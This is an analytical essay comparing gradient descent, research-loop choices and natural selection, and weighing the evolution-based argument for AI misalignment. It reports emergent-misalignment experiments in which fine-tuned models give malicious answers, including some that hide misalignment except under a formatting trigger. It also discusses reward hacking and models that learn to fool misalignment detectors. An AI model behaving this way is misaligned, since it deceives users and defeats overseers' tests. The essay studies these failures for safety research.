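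If gradient descent corresponds to evolution, the weights correspond to the genome, and the table suggests that gradient descent can store tens of times more information in one training run than selection has stored in the human lineage. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the genome as a narrow bottleneck. It doesn't necessarily mean that gradient descent did tens of times more design work, because one rule in the genome can shape millions of neurons, and nothing expands a model's weights in this way.

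Under "genome = code", these ratios compare what an adult has learned with the DNA the adult was born with, not evolution with gradient descent. The genome's counterpart is the training recipe. A generous guess for the recipe was 20,000 bits, about 20,000 times less than the genome's 420 million. The weights correspond to synapses, the connections between neurons. At 1,000 connections per neuron, a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, or 12,500 for every weight in the model. Even a model with a trillion weights would have only a hundredth as many weights as the brain has synapses.

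The 16-gigabyte file of weights looks large compared with a genome and tiny compared with a brain. The comparison with a brain is the better one, but some of the bits in the weights correspond to innate structure and should be compared with the genome instead. Nobody knows how to separate those bits from the rest.

### When the only feedback is pass or fail

In pretraining, every token gives the model some feedback. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, an attempt may run to thousands of tokens but produce only one result. Like the result of a yes-or-no ablation, it carries at most 1 bit, so a million attempts supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Predictable results carry less. If the model passes one time in a hundred, each result carries 0.08 bits on average. A grade from 1 to 100 could supply up to 6.6 bits per attempt, and separate scores for each step could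 supply more.

The limit applies to the weights as well. Suppose Bob has the same starting model, questions, training code and random seed as Alice. He can generate exactly the same attempts, and he lacks only the list of passes and fails. Once he has it, he can compute the final weights. Training may have changed all 8 billion of them, but the changes contain no more new information than the list.

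If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small change to the model should be able to hold them. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest standard correction has 8,192 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

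In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even this smallest correction did as well as training all the weights. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits, and the correction had about 3 million numbers to store them. When the models learned from large sets of example answers instead, small corrections ran out of capacity and did worse than training all the weights.

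*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning that changed only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes at 16 bits each. Training on example answers needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

Twenty-six bytes can't contain school mathematics, so the ability must have been in the pretrained weights already. The 13 numbers made the model use it more reliably, much as a 50-bit password can unlock a million-bit message. But GSM8K is easy for this kind of model, which could solve many of the problems beforehand, so the result doesn't show that 13 numbers would be enough to teach a model something it couldn't do at all.

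The one-bit limit also applies only to information from outside, and a system can work out a great deal for itself. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without human games. If Bob had the rules, the code and the seed, he could rebuild its weights without a message from Alice. That accounting implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues say clearly misses the point.

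One answer is that the amount of information depends on how much compute the observer has. Rebuilding AlphaZero's weights would require repeating thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips, so an observer who can't do that would learn a lot about chess from the weights.

Finzi and colleagues showed the same effect with cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, either on or off, that all update at once by a fixed rule. The rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits. They ran three of the rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models learned one rule almost immediately and made no progress on another, whose output was effectively random for them. On the third, rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly throughout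 training and the estimated epiplexity was high, which shows that an 8-bit rule and some computation can produce data with a lot for a model to learn.

Pass-or-fail rewards limit how much information a model can get from a grader, but not how much the model can improve. However, AlphaZero also learned from the moves its own search favored, which gave it richer feedback than wins and losses alone. Language models that learn only from the final result of each attempt don't get this extra feedback.

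### Whose information is it?

Most of the information in a pretrained language model's weights comes from the people who wrote the training text. The starting weights contain no knowledge, and the training code is short. Nearly everything else someone would need to rebuild the weights is data. Gradient descent moves information from the text into the network, and if the data were random, the network would learn nothing useful.

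The kind of data also matters a great deal. With equal compute, Finzi and colleagues found the most learnable structure in web text, less in records of chess games, and the least in small pictures. The pictures contained the most total information, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail, such as the exact value of each pixel. The greater learnable structure in text may partly explain why models trained on it can do so many other things.

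Researchers decide which text goes in and how to present it, though they don't write most of it. A filter that keeps half of 10 billion web pages makes 10 billion yes-or-no decisions, but the rule behind them may fit in a few lines. Even a choice between two formats, which takes one bit to specify, can change what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. The second format was harder to predict, but models trained on it learned more structure. Those models did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead.

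Gradient descent can also give a model skills that the writers of its training text never used. A mystery novelist may choose the murderer first and then invent the clues. A model that predicts the name on the last page has to reason from the clues to the murderer instead.

A simpler experiment shows that this happens. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and showed the model the table with some entries missing. The program that generated the sequences had the full table, so it only had to look up probabilities. The model learned to look up the entries it could see and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, which the program had no method for doing.

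Natural selection raises the same question about credit, because the information it puts into a genome comes from the environment, through the environment's effect on which animals survive and breed. Natural selection did much to design the human body, and gradient descent did much to design a language model, if credit for a design belongs to the process that extracts the information and uses it, but not if credit belongs to the source of the information.

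Some of gradient descent's advantage in bits comes from having better material, though. It works from text in which people have already recorded much of what they found out, including their mathematics, their medicine and their explanations of both, while natural selection had only births and deaths to work from.

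## Which loop decides a model's goals and character?

Gradient descent puts nearly all the information into a model's weights, but researchers choose the training data, the rewards and any written instructions used in training. Those choices may take only a few bits to specify, yet they can change a model's whole character.

A toy model with a single weight, z, shows how. It answers a question correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). If the grader rewards wrong answers instead, the expected reward is 1 − p, and the slope is −p(1 − p). Suppose the model starts with 80% right answers and each training step adds the slope to z. The model reaches 99% right answers after about 100 steps under the first grader, and 99% wrong answers after about 115 under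 the second. In a network with 8 billion weights, swapping the graders would reverse the first change to every weight, even though the choice between two graders is only one bit of information.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at OpenAI on o3-mini, a reasoning model. They trained versions of it on coding tasks and on requests for health, legal and car-maintenance advice, using a grader that rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers. Models trained to be inaccurate also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In their written reasoning, these models mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy", much more often. A score carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents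 it.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour "emergent misalignment". Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code and answers that each contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

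*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from that study. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. The model trained on the second dataset learned to write exactly the same code as the original misaligned model, so the misalignment must have come from the context. Betley and colleagues argued that insecure code implies bad intentions only if nobody asked for it.

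Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. In every field, fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. When they mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad.

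The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of the harmful data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to 20%.

Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) caused some misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, but popular tastes had no such effect. In a similar test in *Position* (2026), 5.9% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, about the same share as another team had found after training on harmful code.

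The effect is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) detected it in only 6 of 23 tests after correcting for the number of tests, and found it more severe in larger models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on thirteen datasets and found big differences between models but no clear relationship with model size. It used only one training seed for each combination, so some differences may be due to chance.

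### Why so little data is enough

The villain probably comes from pretraining, since six thousand examples can't fully describe one and most of them are about something else. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature that became more active had responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to speech by morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

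In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did the same with four open models. Increasing a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Gradient descent therefore seems to learn many characters from the pretraining text, and fine-tuning makes one of them more likely to appear. When the fine-tuning data contains bad advice, playing a malicious character lowers the loss by making that advice more probable, but the model also takes on the character's other habits. This would explain why a tiny change to the weights can be enough. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by applying the smallest possible LoRA correction to a single weight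 matrix.

Researchers can also prevent much of this effect with very few bits. Tan and colleagues added one sentence to the training examples, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and left it out when they tested the model. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it was much less misaligned in general than a model trained without the sentence. At 10 bits per word, the sentence takes 60 bits to describe. A sentence of similar form that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such benefit.

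They call this inoculation prompting. In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. The instruction had already made Spanish likely, so gradient descent did little to make the model speak Spanish everywhere.

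Researchers can't easily predict which small changes will work. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), inoculation prompts also protected models that learned to exploit flaws in a reward during reinforcement learning. Their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned such exploits. The same study trained models on synthetic documents that described these exploits as compatible with good behaviour. The models came to express this belief, but it didn't protect them.

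Small changes can also hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models on eight open-ended questions. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format each answer as a Python string:

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
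|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another test, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

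Later training on good examples reduces misalignment but may not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after just 35 steps only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, even after training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format, about ten times the rate without it.

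### Are the optimizer and architecture neutral?

All these experiments changed data, rewards or instructions. Pope expects other design choices to matter much less for values. He thinks using the Lion optimizer instead of Adam would have very little effect on a language model's "niceness", except by changing how well training converges. Architecture choices also seem "values neutral" to him, unlike data choices. If he is right, much of researchers' ablation work improves a model's abilities but has little effect on its character.

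He reasons that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, whichever optimizer is used. He expects alignment methods to keep working after most technical advances with some ordinary engineering, such as retuning hyperparameters, except for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He proposes testing this by picking an alignment technique and a capability advance at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

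The evidence for the data half of his claim is strong, but nobody seems to have tested the other half directly. A direct test would train models that differ only in optimizer or architecture and compare their behavior, and the closest experiments measure something slightly different.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked a small Llama model's stance on topics such as abortion through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning set the stances, and three preference-optimization algorithms then left them almost unchanged. This fits Pope's view, but the two preference datasets also had little effect, so the study can't show that data matters more than the algorithm at that stage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for a narrow fine-tuning task and found none that clearly reduced the resulting broad misalignment while letting the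 model learn the task equally well.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that an optimizer affects what kind of solution a network finds as well as how fast it gets there. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimizers can lead to different ones. They recommend designing optimizers to produce desired properties. Their argument weakens the assumption that optimizers matter only for convergence, though it doesn't show that niceness is one of the properties that vary.

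*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports a case where the choice of pretraining optimizer had a lasting effect. Among small models pretrained on large amounts of data, those pretrained with Muon forgot more during later fine-tuning than those pretrained with AdamW, a version of Adam, whichever optimizer did the fine-tuning. The experiment used mathematics problems, but if the same happened to good behaviour learned in post-training, the choice of pretraining optimizer could indirectly affect character.

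Architecture also makes some difference to how models represent information. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) measured how often two models agreed on which item in a set was closest to a given one. In one set, pairs of Transformers agreed 39% of the time, and pairs that included Mamba, a different type of network, agreed 23%. Every pair agreed at least 35 times as often as chance would predict. Models with such similar representations could easily learn similar characters from the same text, but nobody has shown that they do.

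Pope is probably right that data matters much more than the optimizer, but too little testing has been done to call the optimizer "neutral". His division also leaves out the reward function, which is neither data nor architecture, and a one-bit change to it can reverse a model's behaviour.

### An automated search for better behaviour

If small recipe changes can make a model worse, a search over recipes should be able to improve it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 run this search. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, the agents tried to improve an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

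Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

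The best method reduced the failure in all ten cases on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations.

This took little search. Chen and colleagues describe a typical best result as the best of roughly 150 scored methods, or 7.2 selection bits if the methods were independent candidates. The agents could learn more than that because they saw the earlier scores. The upper limit for the agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment was half a bit per test. At that rate, 150 tests would supply 75 bits. The training runs took about 75 GPU-hours altogether, far less than a single FineWeb ablation.

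As with other recipes, the agents relied heavily on foresight. They began with a survey of published methods, and in one test, removing the survey cut their gains on flattery from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement. The test compared single runs, so the difference may be partly luck. Chen and colleagues also tested ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods scored higher, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

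In a further experiment with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The search optimized the Petri score itself in this experiment, so the 65% may be somewhat inflated.

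The research loop can therefore change specific habits quickly and cheaply when it has a good way to measure them. That condition is a serious limit. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. They also couldn't work on failures that nobody had thought to measure. Some failures may appear only during days of independent work, which would make each test far more expensive. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

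### Training against a test or discarding the runs that fail

Developers can use a test for bad behaviour in either loop. They can add it to the training loss, so that gradient descent pushes the model to pass, or they can run it only after training and discard any model that fails.

An example in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows why the two aren't equivalent. Suppose only 10% of a team's training ideas produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model pass.

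If the team trains against the test, gradient descent will probably make that small change. Nearly every model then passes, and still only about 10% are aligned. If the team instead picks ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Someone who wants to give money to a French speaker faces the same choice. They can ask strangers to translate a sentence, which works fairly well, but if they put the sentence on a poster beforehand, they will attract people who have looked up the translation.

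Selection bits help to explain the difference. In the example, 18% of models pass, so discarding the others applies −log₂ 0.18, or about 2.5 bits. Discarding them can't make any kind of model more than 1/0.18, or 5.6, times as common. If one training run in a million produces a model that fools the test, at most 5.6 in a million of the passing models will be ones that fool it. Gradient descent follows slopes instead of sampling at random, so it has no such limit and can find a way to fool the test that chance would almost never produce.

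Repeated discarding can lose this advantage as the number of bits grows. After 20 bits of selection, the limit is a factor of a million, and models that fool the test could make up nearly all of those that pass. A team would need about a million independent runs to apply that much pressure by discarding alone. But it can get there much faster by using each score to decide what to try next, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. Of the 39 methods flagged for cheating in that study, 26 were repeats of the same method in the hope of a luckier score. For most of the study, Chen and colleagues kept Petri out of the search so it could serve as an independent check.

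Discarding also works less well if the team's ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. The average is still 10%. If the team keeps going until a model passes, that model has a 69% chance of being aligned in the first case and no chance in the second, or about 35% overall instead of 50%. A long series of failures should make the team suspect that none of its ideas work.

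The test also has to be good at telling aligned models from misaligned ones. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely as the others to pass, discarding the models that fail raises the chance that a remaining model is aligned to about 2%. Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe model would have passed a test made up of ordinary questions.

The reply *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that teams may not be able to afford many retries. If 18% of runs pass, a team needs 5.6 runs on average to get one that does, which would cost $56 billion if each run cost $10 billion.

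The reply also argues that training against a test can sometimes be the better choice. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

Training against the test usually pushes the last ratio towards 1, but it may also improve the odds before the test. This could happen if a model's values form early, while it is still too weak to fake good behaviour, and then persist. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the team would do better than the 50% it gets from discarding, even if the test could no longer tell good models from bad ones. Nobody knows whether values form this way in frontier models.

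The reply recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to find out which training ideas are bad, then dropping those ideas. The team would learn more from each failed run this way than by just trying again. But the test would then influence the recipe, so the team would still need a second test that it had never used to choose anything.

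## Does a weak research loop undercut the evolution-based argument for misalignment?

Developers test models for bad behaviour because training a model on an objective doesn't guarantee that the objective will become the model's goal. A well-known argument for expecting a mismatch is based on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people want many other things, and some use contraception to avoid having children at all. Training that rewards an AI system for one thing might likewise produce a system with a different goal.

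The research loop probably adds less than a kilobyte of information to one model generation. This is a problem for the evolution-based argument if that argument requires a strong evolutionary search somewhere in AI development. Whether it does depends on which AI process corresponds to evolution.

### The argument and the "sharp left turn"

Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Training searches for a network that scores well, and that network may itself be an optimizer, which looks for actions that serve its own objective. Inner misalignment occurs when that objective differs from the training objective. The paper uses humans as its example from nature.

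Yudkowsky puts it more strongly in a passage that *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* quotes. He says that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't create a system that goes on pursuing that function in new environments. His evidence is that humans don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness, although selection for it was exact and simple. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the reasoning, which has roughly these steps:

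1. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness.
2. It produced humans, the only case we have of a process creating general intelligence.
3. Humans don't try to maximize their genetic fitness.
4. So a process that optimizes for one thing doesn't, by default, produce intelligent systems that want that thing.

A speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* adds that the gap can grow with time. Parental love once led fairly reliably to more surviving descendants. That connection is much weaker in industrial societies, where parents have many more ways to look after the people they love.

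The evolution-based argument only requires a process that reliably favours one outcome. Neither evolution nor gradient descent literally has goals. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) objects that fitness isn't a goal of evolution, but one commenter there accepted most of its facts about evolution and still found natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment.

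The "sharp left turn" is a separate prediction, made by Nate Soares in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), that AI systems will at some point start to work really well in domains far beyond their training, but that their alignment will not carry over. A system could have the wrong goals without such a jump in capability, so evidence against the jump is not automatically evidence against misalignment. A jump also wouldn't have to cause misalignment, since a system could become much more capable and keep the right goals.

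### Pope's reply

Pope thinks both human outcomes have explanations that are specific to evolution. According to Pope, a developer who wanted to reproduce the human jump by the same mechanism would have to do three things:

- build an inner learner whose own training signal includes nothing about what the developer wants
- give that learner about a billion times more optimization than the outer process
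- let it run without supervision, limits or intervention.

The inner learner here is the brain's learning process, not the adult intelligence it produces. It learns from signals such as prediction errors, pain and the taste of sugar, none of which measures genetic fitness. Evolution shaped only this learner and its rewards, whereas gradient descent changes the model's behaviour directly.

This also affects what we can infer from contraception. Pope objects to the common description of humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed in the modern world, because nobody alive today was trained on the savannah. Each person learns from scratch, so ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data. A difference between two such runs doesn't show how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

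*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* goes further and argues that evolution had next to no chance of making people value genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. People therefore couldn't differ in how much they valued it, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. A language model, by contrast, is pretrained on text full of discussion of honesty, helpfulness and what people want.

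The billionfold gap comes from Pope's count of brain updates in one generation. He doubts that AI developers would ever divide their compute so unevenly. He cites an experiment with Model Agnostic Meta Learning, a two-level method, that used 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer one. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner loop's compute and got about the same performance.

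The simplest difference is that developers can supervise a model as it learns. They can stop a run, look at what the model is doing and change the reward, whereas nothing in evolution intervenes when a child starts to learn habits that will reduce its fitness.

Pope compares evolution to a carmaker run by insane space clowns, who fit landmines instead of hubcaps. Their cars sometimes explode, but this is no evidence that other companies' cars will. He concludes that once we understand why evolution produced its results and know that those reasons don't apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI development.

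*The evolution argument sucks* (2026) supports his view that evolution produces a type of body and brain. A training run, by contrast, produces one particular AI. To set a goal, a genome would have to make every organism of that type grow up wanting the same abstract thing in any environment, which looks impossible. The equivalent for a developer would be setting an AI's goals using only the architecture and hyperparameters, which nobody is trying to do.

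The essay also questions whether humans are all that misaligned, because most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, and the drives that seem misaligned helped create industrial civilisation and its enormous population. A commenter replied that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as aligned is a matter of interpretation, but a similar degree of alignment in an AI would not reassure developers who needed it to follow their intentions closely.

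### How much evidence is one case?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, replied in 2023 that Pope's conditions are far too strict. He argued that it makes no difference whether a developer creates an inner optimizer deliberately, and that a learner doesn't have to be a billion times stronger than the process that trained it, only strong enough where it matters. He added that supervision may also fail if the supervisor is slower or less capable than the system it watches.

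Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misread the list, which gives the conditions for a jump that happens for the same reasons as the human one, not the conditions for misalignment in general. The reply is fair, but it means that a developer who meets none of the three conditions has avoided only one route to misalignment. The model could still have the wrong goals for other reasons.

They also disagreed about whether the way humans turned out is evidence about AI risk. Mowshowitz argued that if humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness and built civilisation slowly and steadily, we would surely be less worried about AI, so what happened instead must be a reason to worry more. Pope thought such a world was close to impossible. Given how evolution works, he would have expected humans to turn out as they did whether or not optimization generally tends to produce misaligned systems.

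Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this:

odds after = odds before × P(human outcome | general tendency) / P(human outcome | no general tendency).

Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that there is a general tendency, and that such a tendency would have made the human outcome certain.

| Chance of the human outcome without a general tendency | Evidence from humans, in bits | Confidence afterwards |
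|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 32% |
| 50% | 1 | 46% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 81% |

Mowshowitz is right that the human case provides no evidence only if its outcome was certain anyway. But Pope's explanation of why people don't value genetic fitness is convincing enough that one of the upper rows seems closer to the truth, so the human case should change our views only a little.

*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* points out that human learning provides much more evidence than evolution about how rewards lead to values. Humans evolved only once, but billions of people have each learned their values with somewhat different brains and surroundings, and researchers can still observe that happening. One commenter objected that people all have similar abilities, whereas evolution produced minds at many levels of ability, from insects to humans. That range makes evolution more relevant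 to AI systems that far exceed us, although it provides little evidence about how any particular training method sets their goals.

### If gradient descent corresponds to evolution

This mapping doesn't include researchers, so a weak research loop doesn't change the argument's strength. That depends instead on whether it matters that gradient descent works on behaviour directly.

One of Pope's critics would have expected the same kind of failure even if evolution had selected among behaviours instead of reward systems. He argued that many different functions fit any complicated set of training data, and that most of them do badly in situations outside it.

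A small example shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every situation a model can meet, which makes 1,024 situations, and the model must answer yes or no in each. If training covers 1,000 of them, the other 24 can each be answered either way, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million, fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them gives the intended answer everywhere. A rule chosen at random from these would be wrong in about half of the 24 new situations.

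But neural networks do far better than this on new examples of a familiar kind, so training clearly favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. Researchers call this inductive bias. The critic accepted this but said he saw no reason to think the bias favours good goals. Pope replied that the bias depends mostly on how parameters turn into behaviour, which works very differently for a genome and for a network's weights. If he is right, we can't learn from the record of evolution which goals gradient descent favours, good or bad.

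A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* suggested dropping evolution from the argument. A low loss shows that a network does well on its training data, but not how, so we can't infer from the loss alone how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. None of Pope's objections to the analogy apply to this version, but it is weaker than Yudkowsky's because it gives a reason to be uncertain about a model's goals, not to expect bad ones.

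### If researchers correspond to evolution

In the "genome = code" version of the analogy, researchers take evolution's place. Pope has said that people often try to defend the analogy this way when he explains his objections. He rejects this defense because programmers' reasons for choosing an optimizer are nothing like the reasons evolution arrived at one.

Byrnes thinks the warning holds despite this objection. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he agrees that evolution isn't a great analogy and replaces it with a fictional story. In one version, a demigod named Ev designs humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm, then adds a dislike of injury, a taste for sugar and other sensible drives. She tests her humans, adjusts the design and leaves them alone.

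The humans go on to invent ice cream and video games. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger Ev gave them, and others care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Ev understood every drive she installed but still could not have predicted what people would end up wanting. The problem arises without blind selection, because the rewards only approximate her goal and the learners have time and freedom to create situations she never tested.

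A weak research loop makes AI development more like the human case in one respect, the large imbalance between the inner and outer processes. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 16 billion bits, at least two million times what researchers add to one generation. The inner process also takes far more steps. If each gradient step uses 15 million tokens, a run of 15 trillion tokens takes a million steps before the developers can learn from the finished model. Pope suggests looking for an evolution-style inner optimizer in a part that updates about a billion times more often than the outer process. The ratio here is a thousand times smaller than that, but still far from one to one.

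The gap between gradient descent and the researchers' search disappears if we measure it in compute, because labs use most of their research compute outside the final training runs. But gradient descent also does most of the arithmetic in those other runs. Pope's claim that developers don't give the inner process vastly more optimization is therefore right if we compare compute, but wrong if we count steps or bits.

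That doesn't mean AI will repeat the human jump, which Pope attributes to culture saving what people had learned, since AI developers already save text, code and sometimes weights. But because of the imbalance, the division of labour can't by itself make a model's goals safe. Their safety depends on which rewards the researchers choose and how well they can correct them.

A weak research loop could make it easier to choose rewards well. Evolution built up drives for food, sex, comfort and much else over a very long time, and nobody reviewed them. A training recipe of a few thousand bits has little room for drives that nobody meant to include, and people can read most of it. The exception is a reward model, a network that learns to imitate human judgements and then scores the main model's answers. Its preferences are as hard to read as any other network's.

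But a short training recipe can still be unsafe, because having fewer built-in proxies helps only if the remaining ones are good. Swapping a grader that rewards right answers for one that rewards wrong answers changes a single bit, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that such small changes can alter a model's whole character.

A weak research loop also has fewer chances to correct bad proxies. In the comments on *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Wei Dai notes that evolution had millions or billions of training runs to find drives that worked, with little risk of a global catastrophe if one run went wrong. OpenAI has released only six whole-number versions of its main model, most recently GPT-6 in September 2026. If a flaw in the reward produces visible misbehaviour in one test out of 1,000, a team that runs 100 tests has a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). With 3,000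 tests, the chance is 95%.

Researchers can partly make up for a weak research loop. Once they understand a flaw, they can repair it in the next run, whereas natural selection removes a harmful drive only if the drive leaves its carriers with fewer descendants over many generations. Researchers can also anticipate some flaws before training starts. But they can't repair a flaw that none of their tests reveals, and if a model behaves well in every test, they have no reason to look further.

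A weak research loop seems to weaken the analogy with evolution without reducing the danger much. It removes the worry that blind selection has filled models with hidden drives, but Ev had no blind selection to worry about either.

### When the learner works alone

Pope's point about supervision is strongest while models learn only when developers train them. Byrnes thinks this may change. He describes mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data.

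Byrnes breaks such progress into three parts: people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. He thinks Pope's account of human history explains how people pass ideas on but not how they tell good ideas from bad. Language models already absorb ideas on a huge scale, so on Pope's account they have had their version of the human jump. If Byrnes is right, the more important change comes when a system can judge its own ideas in fields without an answer key, and keep what it learns.

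Pope also thinks AI progress could speed up a great deal if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own new training data. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities, because neither would draw on a billionfold reserve of unused learning. He also thinks developers could study both in current systems before the stakes become high.

Byrnes objects to treating new data as the main limit. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, because they have better ideas about what to measure and what the results mean. Often the data have already been published, but nobody has analysed them well. An AI system with good judgement could therefore get far ahead of its supervisors without running many experiments that they would notice.

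In January 2025 he thought that public models lacked this ability to any significant degree. They could reject a bad idea within a conversation, but the correction was lost when it ended. One commenter on Pope's post asked whether models that reason at great length before answering already come close to meeting the three conditions. Another pointed out that developers can train on the contents of the reasoning as well as the final result, while evolution has no access to what an animal perceives or thinks. The same commenter added that the model doesn't return to a random state afterwards, so it keeps whatever it has learned about human values.

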